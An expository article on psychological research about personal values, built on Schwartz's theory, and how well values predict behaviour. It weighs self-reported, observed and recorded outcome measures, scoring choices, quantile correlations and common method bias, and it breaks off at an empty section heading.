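# Self-reported and observed behaviour as outcome measures in research on values

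## What value researchers measure and what they try to predict

Psychologists who study personal values examine how far those values explain what people do. Values are broad goals, such as security or helping others, that people treat as guiding principles and rank against one another. Researchers measure them with a questionnaire and test whether they predict an outcome measure, which is a record of behaviour. Very often this record comes from the same questionnaire, so each person reports both her values and her behaviour in one sitting.

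Maria, an invented respondent, reads about somebody who finds it important "to protect the natural environment from pollution or destruction" and ticks "very much like me". The line comes from the newest European values questionnaire, which Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) present in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*. Later she answers that she often turns things off to save energy at home. Her home also has an electricity meter. With a few hundred respondents like Maria, a researcher could check whether the value ratings correlate with the answers about saving energy or with the metered electricity use, and the two results may differ. Maria's answer depends on what she remembers and how she would like to appear. The meter reading depends on neither, but it includes everything the household uses, such as her son's gaming computer,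 and it is higher in a large flat than in a small one, whatever the tenants' values.

### Values and their circle

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, built the theory that most of this research now uses. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), written for the European Social Survey, a large cross-national questionnaire study, he gives values six features. They are beliefs bound up with feeling, and they refer to desirable goals. They hold across situations, so honesty can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an attitude or a norm usually concerns one particular object or action. People use them as standards for judging acts and other people. The last two features matter most for prediction. Each person ranks values by importance, and the ranking guides action because most acts serve some values and work against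 others. Going to church, for example, may express tradition and conformity but mean giving up some pleasure and excitement.

People tend to be satisfied with their own values, which complicates measuring them by self-report. The opening chapter of *Values and Behavior*, edited by Roccas and Sagiv (2017), reports that students and other adults rated their satisfaction with their own values at 4.32 and 4.36 on a five-point scale. Hardly anybody rejects a value outright. Even power, which ranks last in most societies, averages about 2.4 on a scale where 0 means "not important" and 3 means "important". Schwartz recognised that ratings might be lip service, but he pointed to research in Finland and Israel that found no relation between people's tendency to present themselves favourably and their tendency to call values important.

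He derived ten values from three needs that every human group has to meet: the bodily needs of individuals, coordination with others, and the survival of the group. The ten values form a circle. A single act can serve neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, while opposite values conflict, as when somebody pursuing personal success has no time left for people who need help. The rows of the table follow the circle, so the value in the last row is a neighbour of the value in the first.

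| Group | Value | Central goal | Finer values in the 2012 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern, nature, tolerance |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring, dependability |
| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Interpersonal, rules |
| Conservation | Tradition | Keeping up the customs of a culture or religion | Tradition, humility |
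| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability | Societal, personal |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance, resources, face |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | No change |
| Self-enhancement and openness | Hedonism | Pleasure | No change |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | No change |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought, action |

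In Schwartz's circle of values, self-transcendence lies opposite self-enhancement, and openness to change lies opposite conservation. He found this arrangement in samples from 67 countries. He regarded the boundaries between the ten values as arbitrary because the circle is a continuum, and in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided it into 19. They could distinguish all 19 in the answers of 6,059 people from ten countries. The finer distinctions sometimes improve prediction. They cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which valuing the security of society strongly predicted the view that immigration does harm, while valuing one's own security did not. In Maria's case the relevant value is universalism–nature, and a score for universalism as a whole would mix it with her views on justice and tolerance.

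*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) predicts that the relation between values and any outcome should decline steadily in both directions around the circle from the value with the strongest positive relation. Religiosity follows this pattern, with its highest correlation for tradition and its lowest for hedonism. If people saved energy almost entirely out of concern for nature, saving energy should correlate most strongly with universalism and most weakly, or negatively, with power and achievement. A different pattern would suggest mixed motives, which are likely because saving electricity also saves money.

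### From portraits to scores

Schwartz's first instrument had people rate abstract terms such as "social justice" as guiding principles in their lives, and respondents with little schooling found it hard. His next instrument, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, uses short descriptions of people. One of them, "It is important to this person to develop their own opinions", stands for self-direction. The respondent rates how much like her this person is: "very much like me" (6), "like me" (5), "somewhat like me" (4), "a little like me" (3), "not like me" (2) or "not like me at all" (1). Schwartz had respondents compare the portrait with themselves, rather than themselves with the portrait, because thinking about oneself brings to mind so many characteristics that the one in the portrait may get lost among them.

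Several versions of the questionnaire are in use. The European Social Survey used a 21-item form for its first eleven rounds, then switched in its twelfth (2025–26) to a 20-item form with one sentence per portrait and no gendered pronouns. Sommer and colleagues warn against directly comparing scores from the two forms. Short forms are also less reliable. Reliability is the share of variation in a score that would recur if somebody repeated the measurement, and researchers commonly estimate it from how strongly the items for one value correlate with each other. Schwartz puts the average reliability for the ten values, estimated this way, at .57 on the 21-item form and .77 on the longest form, which has 57 items. The lower figure is partly by design, because he chose varied items so that two or three could cover a broad value.

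A person's raw score for a value is the mean of her answers to its items. Most researchers then centre the score by subtracting the mean of all her answers on the questionnaire. Suppose Maria gives the nature portrait a 6 and averages 5.2 over all the portraits, while Tom gives it a 5 and averages 3.1. Maria's raw score is higher, but her centred score is 0.8 and Tom's is 1.9, so nature matters more to Tom, relative to his other values, than it does to Maria. Schwartz calls some correction of this kind critical because people use the response scale differently and because trade-offs between values guide behaviour. GESIS, a German research institute for the social sciences, recommends centred scores both for comparing people's priorities and for relating values to other variables.

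### The correlation coefficient

The usual measure of how closely values and behaviour go together is the correlation coefficient, r. To compute it, a researcher first converts each person's two scores into standard scores, which give the distance above or below the average in standard deviations. The coefficient is the average product of the two:

r = (1/n) × Σ (standard score on the value × standard score on the behaviour)

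When people above the average on one measure tend to be above it on the other, most of the products are positive and so is r. It ranges from −1 to 1. At 0 there is no linear relation, and at 1 either score determines the other exactly. The formula treats the two measures alike, so r cannot show which comes first. People who value nature may save energy for that reason, but people may also notice that they save energy and conclude that they must care about nature. Ronald Fischer, a psychologist at Victoria University of Wellington, takes this second possibility seriously in his chapter of the collection by Roccas and Sagiv.

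Psychologists often call an r of .10 small, .30 medium and .50 large, after the statistician Jacob Cohen. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, consider these labels meaningless without something to compare them with, and report that Cohen came to regret them. They prefer to compare an effect with familiar ones or convert it into counts. The conversion treats both measures as having only two categories, high and low, with half the people in each. The percentage of people scoring high on the value who also score high on the behaviour is then 50 + 50r.

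| r | r² | High on the behaviour, among people high on the value | High on the behaviour, among people low on the value | A familiar effect of roughly this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | .01 | 55 in 100 | 45 in 100 | Antihistamines against a runny nose (.11) |
| .30 | .09 | 65 in 100 | 35 in 100 | Men weighing more than women (.26) |
| .50 | .25 | 75 in 100 | 25 in 100 | Height and weight in US adults (.44) |

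The second column holds the shared variance, the proportion of the variation in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Funder and Ozer think it a bad guide to the size of an effect, and they illustrate this with a game in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and wins the value of each coin that lands heads. The dime is worth twice as much as the nickel, and its correlation with the winnings is also twice as large (.894 against .447). Squaring the correlations gives 20 per cent for the nickel and 80 per cent for the dime, which makes the dime look four times as important. Shared variance can exaggerate differences between outcome measures in the same way. If a correlation drops from .30 to .15 when a researcher replaces a self-report with a meter reading, it has halved, but the shared variance has fallen by three quarters, from 9 per cent to a little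 over 2.

Funder and Ozer cite a survey of 708 pooled correlations from social and personality psychology, which average .19, with a quarter above .29. They suspect that an r of .40 or more in psychological research is usually a gross overestimate.

Centring, which subtracts each person's mean rating from their scores, can change these coefficients considerably. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, object to it as a routine step because someone who rates every value low may not live by guiding principles, and centring removes that information. They computed correlations with and without centring for 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. Self-direction correlated .23 with a sense of direction in life on raw scores and .11 on centred ones, while the correlation for security changed sign, from .07 to −.08. Tradition's correlation with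 attendance at religious services barely changed, from .27 to .26. Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, ran a simulation and concluded that no general rule is possible, because either centring or not centring can bias results, depending on the data. A difference between two studies may therefore come from the scoring, which is worth checking before looking for a cause in the behaviour.

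### Five kinds of outcome measure

Outcome measures differ in how much they have in common with the questionnaire used to measure values. The order below reflects this, not their quality.

An intention is the outcome closest to the value rating, because Maria says what she plans to do next winter on the same form and in the same frame of mind in which she rated the portraits. This takes only one question and records her motivation before any obstacle intervenes, but she has not yet acted. Fischer cites an analysis of physical activity in which 46 per cent of 3,899 participants did not follow through on their intentions, and another, of 47 experimental tests, in which intentions correlated only .18 with behaviour.

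The next measure is self-reported behaviour, usually how often respondents did something over a period such as the past six months. It is the easiest way to measure private behaviour and the cheapest way to cover many occasions. But the answers depend on memory and are affected by self-presentation, the wish to look good to others or to oneself. Values are also measured with the same kind of form, which alone may explain some of the agreement between the two sets of answers. Researchers call this shared method variance.

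In an informant report, a partner, friend or peer rates the behaviour instead. Maria's wish to look consistent then no longer shapes both measures, but her partner knows only part of what she does. Fischer's examples of behaviour that others may miss are studying late before an exam and lending things to neighbours. He also warns that people tend to make friends with those who share their values, and that a friend's own values may influence the rating.

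Observed behaviour is what people do while a researcher watches, or in a task with real consequences that the researcher has set up. In a social dilemma game, players choose between keeping money and contributing it to the group. Roccas and Sagiv mention one such game in which benevolence values predicted how much players contributed, and a study in which the same values predicted who volunteered to help an experimenter. The researcher knows that the act took place and that everybody faced the same situation. But the measure is often a single decision, and participants generally know they are being studied.

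Recorded behaviour is at the far end of the range. It includes data from meters, registers, purchase records and device logs. These records can cover months and don't depend on anybody's recall, and Fischer hopes for more measures of actual behaviour from wearable devices. But they don't show why a person acted. A low reading on Maria's meter may mean that she is careful with energy, or that she spent February away from home.

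The correlation between values and the outcome can fall as the outcome moves down this list. Part of the fall may come from removing a bias that had inflated the questionnaire figure, in which case readers should discount the self-report studies. Part may come from noise in the new measure, since one afternoon's choice or one household's meter may be a less reliable indicator of how a person usually behaves. In that case, researchers should observe people for longer.

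### How little of the field measures conduct

In his proposal for the European Social Survey, Schwartz responds to the concern that people may only pay lip service to values by listing many things that values predict, including consumer purchases, cooperation, delinquency, voting and the choice of a medical specialty, in countries from Brazil to China. He calls the list a sample of "behaviors and behavioral intentions", so it includes both ends of the scale of distance.

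In a 2013 review, Fischer and Diana Boer tried to summarise the evidence on how values, attitudes and behaviour are related. Pooling results requires several studies of the same behaviour, and they found very few, if any, so they could analyse only the relation between values and attitudes. Fischer wrote in 2017 that actual behaviour is "largely absent from psychological research" and that investigators now ask what people think, feel or believe they have done. He thought researchers had systematically studied only one kind of behaviour, play in economic games.

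Both descriptions can be true, because a dozen behaviours studied once each make a long list but give no dependable average for any of them. On Fischer's account, a researcher choosing an outcome measure in 2017 had no average correlation between values and conduct outside the games to compare with the figures from questionnaires. Sagiv and Roccas (2021) add in *How Do Values Affect Behavior?* that relatively little is known about the processes through which values affect what people do.

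## Reading a correlation between values and self-reported behaviour

If a paper reports that valuing nature correlates .35 with environmental behaviour, a reader should check the method section before comparing that figure with any other. The correlation can rise or fall, even when people's conduct stays the same, depending on who reported the behaviour, what period they looked back over, which acts the researchers listed, and whether people rated their values before or after reporting the acts.

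If Maria reports her own behaviour, self-presentation can affect both scores. She won't remember everything she did over a year, and she may fill the gaps based on the sort of person she believes she is, which is close to what the values questionnaire measured. If an act on the list resembles one of the value portraits, she partly answers the same question twice. And if she has just ticked "very much like me" beside the nature portrait, she may be reluctant to admit on the next page that she heats an empty flat.

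### Acts chosen to express a value

Researchers who want to cover many everyday acts often use the act-frequency method. They list acts that should express a certain trait or value and ask people how often they did each one. Buss and Craik devised the method for personality traits, and Bardi and Schwartz adapted it to values in 2003. The version for Schwartz's 19 values, the Everyday Behavior Questionnaire, lists 85 acts, four to five per value, each included because judges matched it to that value alone. Respondents say how often they did each act in the past year when they had an opportunity.

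The question refers to opportunity because people differ in how many opportunities they have. Tom may have no sick relatives, so a plain count of days spent nursing somebody would make him look uncaring. Asking about opportunities removes that difference, but Tom now has to estimate two numbers instead of one. Hardly anybody keeps track of the opportunities they let pass, so his self-image can affect his answer more.

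The acts in the table come from studies that used this method. They differ in how much of the answer anyone else could check.

| Value | Act | What an observer or a record could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Security–personal | "Avoid walking alone on a dark street at night" | The route and the hour |
| Tradition | "Celebrated ethnic or religious holidays" | Attendance |
| Universalism–nature | "Avoid buying items that might harm the environment" | What the person bought, but not what she decided against |
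| Power–resources | "Buy luxury brands of clothing so that other people will notice" | The purchase, but not the reason |
| Face | "Wonder whether people are gossiping about me" | Nothing |

Someone who agrees that she buys luxury clothes so that others will notice is reporting both a purchase and a motive, and the motive is almost the same as the value. The item on gossip describes no outward act. Choosing items by how judges matched them to values probably favours such wording, because an act is easiest to match to a value when the item gives the reason for it. The selection therefore builds in some overlap between the value items and the behaviour items.

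In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) set out the reply of researchers who use the method. They explain that the method serves to validate a model of values, so the test is whether each act correlates most strongly with its own value and also positively with the neighbouring ones, as Bardi and Schwartz had found. They accept that the pool of behaviours is "sharply limited", because it leaves out acts that several values promote jointly.

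This is a fair but incomplete defence of the method as a test of the theory. An item that merely restated a value portrait would have the same neighbours and opposites as the portrait, so the circle would reappear among the behaviour items even if nobody had performed the behaviours. The defence also does not establish how strongly values predict behaviour in general, because the questionnaire covers the acts most likely to show a strong relation.

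In *Values and behavior*, Schwartz and Butenko (2014) asked 266 people in Russia to report their values and, using the 85 acts, their behaviour over the past year. The behaviours formed largely the same circle as the values. With 266 people, a correlation of .30 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about .19 to .41, so the sample is better suited to showing that a relation exists than to ranking 19 values by how well they predict behaviour.

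Correlations from studies of this type can be very high. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* (2019), a test of the same theory, reports a correlation of .79 between achievement values and the matching behaviour, and .74 for power over resources, but only .07 for self-direction in action. The two high figures need explaining by the standards of Funder and Ozer, who distrust anything above .40. The statistical method may be part of the explanation, though this needs checking. Schwartz and Butenko used latent factors, which estimate what the items for one value have in common. Correlations between latent factors are higher than those between ordinary scores because they leave out much of the random error in single answers. The rest may well come from items with wording such as "so that other people will notice".

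Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, argue that a value relates to an act only if the person believes that the act expresses the value. One person may switch off the lights to protect the climate, and another to save money. The acts that judges readily match to one value are those whose meaning most people agree on, which excludes much of everyday behaviour.

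### Acts chosen without values in mind

Skimina and colleagues therefore used a list of acts that had not been drawn up with values in mind. They took 209 acts from the Oregon Avocational Interest Scales, an inventory meant to cover the range of everyday activity, from ironing to visiting a casino. Psychology students in Poland gave paper questionnaires to relatives, friends and acquaintances, and 703 people supplied complete data. Respondents signed with nicknames and reported their acts about two weeks before they rated their values, so they had no recent value ratings to match when reporting their acts.

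The answers ranged from "never in my life" to "more than ten times in the past year". This scale is coarse, since a person who prays monthly and a person who prays five times a day give the same answer. Lewis Goldberg, who built the inventory, defended it by arguing that people can tell what they do often from what they do rarely or never, even when they can't give a number.

Most of the correlations were weak. With centred value scores and controls for age and gender, only tradition and self-direction in thought correlated above .30 with several acts. Tradition correlated .36 with giving a blessing at a meal and .34 with prayer, and self-direction in thought correlated .32 with buying a book. Nine of the 19 values had no noticeable pattern of behaviour. Those values may still influence behaviour, because a weak correlation can result from the choice of acts in the inventory. It has few acts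 from work or study and none of cooperation or conflict between people, where achievement and benevolence would mostly matter.

The results for valuing nature give some idea of how much the wording matters:

| Act | Correlation with universalism–nature |
|---|---|
| Changed a habit to have less impact on the environment | .25 |
| Composted food scraps or yard waste | .21 |
| Gardened | .17 |
| Went fishing or hunting | .14 |
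| Picked up litter | .10 |
| Used both sides of a piece of paper before discarding it | .10 |

The strongest correlation is for the only act whose wording includes an environmental motive. Picking up litter and saving paper are just as green, but people also do them out of tidiness or thrift. The wording for composting includes no motive, yet its correlation is nearly as strong, so wording can't be the whole explanation. Still, the correlations for two acts that an environmentalist would count equally can differ by a factor of two and a half.

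For each value, Skimina and colleagues also added up the ten acts that correlated with it most strongly, reversing the negative ones. These totals correlated between .25 and .45 with the values, .32 on average. Totals usually correlate more strongly than single acts because chance influences on each act partly cancel out. But the researchers inflated these correlations by choosing the ten acts from their correlations in the same sample. If none of the 209 acts had any real relation to a value, the ten largest correlations among 703 people would still average about .09 by chance. If those ten acts were also unrelated to each other, their total would correlate about .28 with the value. Real acts are related, as getting drunk and having a hangover are, which lowers the correlation expected by chance. The .45 for tradition is well above that level in any case, but the .25 for face is less clearly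 above it. Choosing the acts in one half of the sample and computing the correlation in the other half would remove this inflation.

The researchers warn that self-presentation and a wish to be consistent may have raised the correlations, though they think the two-week gap weakened the effect of wanting to be consistent. They also suggest that self-presentation is less likely to produce negative correlations, such as the −.19 between valuing rules and becoming intoxicated. That example is not the best support for the point, since a person who wants to look law-abiding has good reason to play down her drinking. The −.17 between valuing power over others and making a bed is more convincing, because few people would try to look powerful by denying that they make their bed.

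### Reports from the last quarter of an hour

In their second study, Skimina and colleagues asked people about the past 15 minutes instead of the past year. They recruited 374 people, mostly young women, who installed an app that prompted them at seven random times a day for a week. At each prompt, participants typed what they had been doing and said whether they had chosen to do it. They then rated how important each of nine goals, such as "avoid danger" or "help people you care about", had been to them during the activity. The researchers kept only the activities participants had chosen and dropped unusable answers, which left 9,416 acts from 369 people.

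Participants did not have to recall a year of behaviour or limit their reports to a list. They most often linked watching television to enjoyment, preparing for school to being better than others, and travelling in a vehicle to avoiding danger. Oddly, they also frequently rated "help someone you did not know" as very important while working, and "gain some advantage for yourself" as very important while eating or sleeping. The researchers concluded that people had not understood these two questions as intended.

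These data don't yield a correlation comparable to those from the first study. The first study concerned how important a value is to someone in general, which Skimina and colleagues call a value trait. The app measured a value state, the importance of a goal during one act, and the same person reported both the act and its motive within about a minute. A participant who has just typed that she is cooking for her family will probably say that she cares about helping them. Such reports are good evidence of why people think they are doing something, but weaker evidence that people who generally rank benevolence high cook more.

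Answers to the app's prompts are also still self-reports. The app recorded when people answered, but nobody checked whether someone who reported cooking was cooking. A participant could describe the same quarter of an hour as "resting" or as "scrolling through my phone", and she could ignore the prompt. If all 374 people had answered seven prompts a day for a week, the researchers would have received 18,326 reports. They received 13,873, about three quarters. Technical faults account for some of the gap. People may also have been less willing to answer during certain activities, and a prompt expired after 45 minutes. Participants rarely reported drinking alcohol, which had been one of the clearest correlates of values in the first study. This may be partly because the app stopped prompting at half past nine in the evening.

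The second study also showed why a correlation near zero can be misleading. People linked working both to outdoing others and to doing what someone else expected, goals from opposing parts of the circle. Skimina and colleagues call such behaviour value-ambivalent, a term from Lönnqvist and colleagues. If half the hard workers in a sample are driven by ambition and half by obedience, neither value will correlate much with hours worked, though both groups act on their values.

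### When a single coefficient hides a pattern

Each correlation discussed so far describes a whole sample, but the relation between a value and behaviour may differ from person to person. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022) propose that the two are only loosely related among people who care little about the value, and more closely related among those who consider it more important. They found the predicted pattern in a large, heterogeneous sample.

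All the behaviour in the study was self-reported. Some of it consisted of everyday acts chosen to express values, as in the Everyday Behavior Questionnaire. The rest was behaviour that circumstances strongly constrain, such as the share of spending that goes on clothing and footwear. Even the spending figures came from respondents rather than bank records.

Lee and colleagues used quantile correlations, which Choi and Shin introduced in *Quantile correlation coefficient* (2018). An ordinary correlation, r, can be calculated from the slopes of two regression lines. One line predicts behaviour from the value, and its slope is the expected change in behaviour per point on the value scale. The other predicts the value from the behaviour. The size of r is the square root of the product of the two slopes, and r has the same sign as the slopes.

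A quantile correlation replaces both lines with lines that follow the edge of the cloud of data points instead of its middle. Ordinary regression places the line so as to make the squared errors as small as possible. Quantile regression counts plain distances and weights them by side. For the 90th percentile, a person above the line costs 0.9 per unit of distance and a person below it only 0.1. Leaving people above the line is therefore expensive, and the line moves up until about 90 per cent of people are below it. For the 10th percentile the weights are the other way round. The researcher fits both lines, behaviour on value and value on behaviour, and combines the slopes as before:

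quantile correlation = ± √(slope of behaviour on value × slope of value on behaviour)

With invented slopes of 0.8 and 0.5 at the 90th percentile, the square root of their product is √0.40, or .63. With slopes of 0.20 and 0.24 at the 10th percentile, it is √0.048, or .22.

Each of these figures uses every respondent but weights them differently. The .63 therefore describes how the upper edge of each measure moves with the other measure, not the correlation among the tenth of people who value something most, though it is easy to misread it that way. Choi and Shin prove that when two measures follow the bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve, the quantile correlation equals r at every percentile. A rise from low to high percentiles is thus a sign that the data depart from that distribution, but it doesn't identify the cause.

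The rise can be large. In *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, Lake, Sneddon and colleagues (2024) followed up the work of Lee and colleagues with between 2,333 and 3,135 Australian adults, relating their values to their behaviour one and two years later. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, report that the quantile correlation between tradition values and traditional behaviour a year later was .22 at the 10th percentile and .63 at the 90th. After two years it was .20 and .66. In Funder and Ozer's conversion, .22 means that 61 in 100 people high on the value are also high on the behaviour, and .63 means that about 82 are. The conversion is only a rough guide here, because Funder and Ozer devised it for ordinary correlations.

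This finding is about differences between people on the same value. It does not mean that the values a society ranks highest predict behaviour best. The researchers in Southwest China found no significant relation between the average importance of the 19 values and the strength of the 19 value–behaviour correlations.

The way the values were scored could also produce part of the rise. In their study of stability, Lake and colleagues had respondents pick the most and the least important value from sets of five. They scored each value as the square root of the ratio of "most" to "least" choices, giving scores from 0.25 to 4. They prefer this score for quantile correlations because it has more distinct points than the alternatives, but those points are very unevenly spaced. A fourfold rise in the ratio moves the score from 0.25 to 0.5 at the bottom of the scale and from 2 to 4 at the top, an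 increase eight times as large. Choi and Shin show that linear rescaling leaves quantile correlations unchanged, but this score stretches the top of the scale nonlinearly, which makes the upper slopes steeper even if the relation between behaviour and the underlying ratio is equally strong throughout.

One result from the same study fits this suspicion. Lake and colleagues correlated 2,875 people's values with the same values two years later and found more stability at higher importance, while personality traits were about equally stable at every level. They interpret this as a basic difference between values and traits. But they measured traits with five-point ratings, whose steps don't widen at the top as those of the value score do. Repeating the analysis on the logarithm of the value score, which makes the steps even, would do much to settle whether the scale explains the difference.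 Lee and colleagues also had to add small random amounts to their data, because they estimated nine percentiles, out to the 10th and 90th, where many people share the same score.

### Could self-presentation produce the same rise?

People who prize a value have more reason to want to be seen living by it. If they also overstate their behaviour, the correlation might rise among those who prize the value most, even if their actual behaviour is no more closely linked to it.

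Choi and Shin showed how this could happen, though their work was not about questionnaires. They generated pairs of normally distributed scores that correlated .5, then added the same random error to both scores, but only for cases in roughly the lowest 5 per cent on both. In that corner the points stretched into a tail and the association became stronger. Applied to the highest scores instead, this is a model of self-presentation, in which some people high on both measures exaggerate both the value and the behaviour and others exaggerate neither. The association becomes stronger because people differ in how much they exaggerate. If everyone at the top added exactly one point to each answer, the association among them would not change.

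How much exaggeration would the figures for tradition require? Treating the top and the bottom of the scale as two groups with ordinary correlations gives a rough answer. Let both measures have a variance of 1 before any exaggeration, let their correlation be r, and let the shared exaggeration add a variance of s to each. The new correlation is then

(r + s) / (1 + s)

A shared term with a quarter of the original variance (s = 0.25) raises a correlation of .22 to .38. Raising it to .63 takes an s of about 1.1, which means that differences in exaggeration would have to be larger than all other differences combined in the answers of people at the top. Self-presentation could plausibly cause a visible rise, but it is unlikely to raise the correlation from .22 to .63 without another contributing factor, such as the scoring or a real effect.

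In the follow-up by Lake, Sneddon and colleagues, people reported their behaviour a year or more after rating their values, so they were not trying to match an answer they had just given. A lasting self-image could still affect both answers. Somebody who thinks of himself as traditional will still do so a year later, and may remember keeping more family customs than he did. The result for clothing and footwear counts against this explanation, because most people gain little credit by overstating the share of their budget that goes on these items, though somebody who values status might. Schwartz's reassuring evidence from Finland and Israel is of limited use here, because it concerned a general tendency to try to look good, not a wish to look good on the one value a person prizes.

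Separating these explanations requires a measure of behaviour that does not depend on the respondent. The researcher would need the values, the self-reports and an observed or recorded measure of the same acts over the same period, all for the same people. Charitable donations would suit this well, because charities record them and Lake, Sneddon and colleagues found the rising pattern when correlating self-reported donations with tradition and universalism values. If the quantile correlations also rise when recorded donations are used, people who prize a value act on it more consistently. If they rise only for self-reported donations, and the gap between reported and recorded donations varies most among people who prize the value, self-presentation is the better explanation.

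Such a study would have to be large, because quantile correlations near the top depend heavily on a few people. The record would have to cover many occasions, because quantile regression needs an outcome with many distinct levels, and a single yes-or-no choice in a laboratory would not be enough. Random noise in the records matters less than it would for an ordinary comparison. If the noise is about equal at all levels of the value, it lowers the whole curve, but a real rise should still be visible, though flatter.

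## Estimating how much a shared questionnaire method adds

Few studies have donation records or meter readings. A researcher who has only a questionnaire can still estimate how much of a correlation between self-reported values and behaviour the method itself could have produced. The estimate requires a list of the factors that push both sets of answers in the same direction, and a model of how their effects add up.

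### What pushes both sets of answers the same way

Some people tend to agree with statements whatever their content. Value portraits encourage this because nearly everybody finds nearly every value at least somewhat important. Maria's ratings averaged 5.2 out of 6, and part of that may reflect a habit of agreeing, which would also lead her to report a higher frequency for each listed behaviour. With enough people like her in a sample, every value correlates positively with every behaviour.

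Centring corrects well for this habit. If the habit adds half a point to each of Maria's ratings, it also adds half a point to her mean, so subtracting the mean removes it. The behaviour scores don't need the same correction, because a habit that affects only one of two measures can't make them correlate. Centring works less well near the top of the scale, because Maria can't add half a point to a 6.

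People also differ in how much of the scale they use. Suppose two respondents have the same priorities and both average 4, but one gives nature a 6 while the other, who avoids the ends of the scale, gives it a 5. Their centred scores are 2 and 1. If the cautious respondent also avoids "very often" when reporting green behaviour, the two differ on both measures although they value and do the same things. Centring removes a person's mean but not the spread of her answers, so it does not correct for this habit. *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024) cites a marketing study in which five response habits, including a tendency to agree, accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the size of the correlations between 14 consumer measures.

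Centring may remove only part of the effect of mood. A respondent who has just had good news may rate everything higher, and centring cancels any increase that is equal across all the portraits. It leaves any effect on particular values, for instance if a cheerful person rates helping others higher but not security. The questionnaire itself can also affect mood. In an experiment that Podsakoff and colleagues describe, people's ratings of how favourable an outcome was and how fair it was correlated .10 when the items were placed among positive ones and .50 when they were placed among negative ones.

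Centring does not correct for respondents' wish to be consistent. Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, in *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (2003), expect this wish to cause the most trouble when people look back on their own attitudes and behaviour, as they do in the act-frequency method. They also describe a related problem, which they call implicit theories, where respondents' beliefs about what goes together can fill gaps in memory. Self-presentation also affects particular values, since Maria may want to look green without wanting to look powerful.

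The last source is the wording and layout of the items. Weijters and colleagues found that items on unrelated topics correlated .04 when they were six places apart and .09 when they were adjacent. For items with similar meanings, the correlation rose from .35 to .62. Centring has no effect here either, because only some of the items resemble each other.

Centring therefore removes a general tendency to give high ratings but leaves most of the bias specific to a single value. This is a problem because a bias that links the nature portrait only to green acts looks exactly like a value guiding behaviour.

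### A model of the observed correlation

In a panel discussion by Brannick, Chan and colleagues (2010), *What is Method Variance and How Can We Cope With It?*, Charles Lance of the University of Georgia set out how these influences combine. Each score has three parts: what the researcher wants to measure (the trait, which here means either the value or the behaviour), the method, and random error. A loading is the correlation between the score and one of these parts, and its square is the share of the score's variance that comes from that part. When both measures use the same method,

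observed r = (true r × trait loading of the value score × trait loading of the behaviour score) + (method loading of the value score × method loading of the behaviour score)

Unreliable measurement makes the first product smaller than the true correlation, and the shared method adds the second product. The observed correlation can therefore be higher or lower than the true one.

If the true correlation is .30 and both trait loadings are .80, the first product is .30 × .80 × .80, or .19. If both method loadings are .45, the second product is .45 × .45, or .20, and the observed correlation is .39. If the behaviour is instead measured by a meter whose errors are unrelated to the questionnaire method, the second product is zero and the observed correlation is .19. The table repeats this calculation for weaker method effects, and all its figures are illustrative.

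| Both method loadings | Share of variance due to method | Observed r, one shared method | Observed r, unrelated methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| .22 | 5% | .24 | .19 |
| .33 | 11% | .30 | .19 |
| .45 | 20% | .39 | .19 |

With method loadings of .22, the questionnaire correlation is below the true .30 even though part of it is artificial. The two errors cancel at a loading of about .33. More generally, with equal loadings on both sides, they cancel when

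share of variance due to method = true r × (1 − share due to the trait)

which here is .30 × .36, or .11.

The same calculation can be used to estimate the true correlation from a published one. Assuming trait loadings of .80, a published correlation of .35 between a value and self-reported behaviour implies a true correlation of .23 if the method loadings are .45, and .47 if they are .22. Readers therefore can't tell from the published correlation alone whether it is an overestimate.

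For methods that differ but are related, such as two parents' reports on the same child, Lance multiplies the second product by the correlation between the methods. If that correlation is .50, the .39 becomes .29. A second questionnaire, filled in on a phone a week later, probably belongs in this category.

### How large the addition is

Researchers usually estimate method variance from studies that measure several characteristics, each by several methods. They count variation that follows the characteristic across methods as trait variance, and variation that follows the method across characteristics as method variance. Podsakoff and colleagues (2024) list seven reviews of such studies, mostly from business research and psychology. The best known is Cote and Buckley's (1987) review of 70 data sets. Doty and Glick (1998) give the highest estimate of method variance, and Lance and colleagues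 (2010) give the joint lowest, 18 per cent.

The last two columns of the table put these estimates into the model, on the assumption that both measures share one method completely.

| Estimate | Trait | Method | Random error | Observed r if the true r is .30 | Observed r if the true r is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doty and Glick | 46% | 32% | 22% | .46 | .32 |
| Cote and Buckley | 42% | 26% | 32% | .39 | .26 |
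| Average of the seven reviews | 41% | 24% | 33% | .36 | .24 |
| Lance and colleagues | 40% | 18% | 42% | .30 | .18 |

None of these is an estimate for values questionnaires, and the estimates vary a good deal with the type of measure. Cote and Buckley found that method accounted for about 41 per cent of the variance in measures of attitudes and 23 per cent in measures of job performance. The estimates may also be too high. Lance points out that researchers sometimes count real differences in behaviour as method effects, as when a supervisor and a colleague rate somebody differently because they see different parts of her work.

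### The case that the bias is serious

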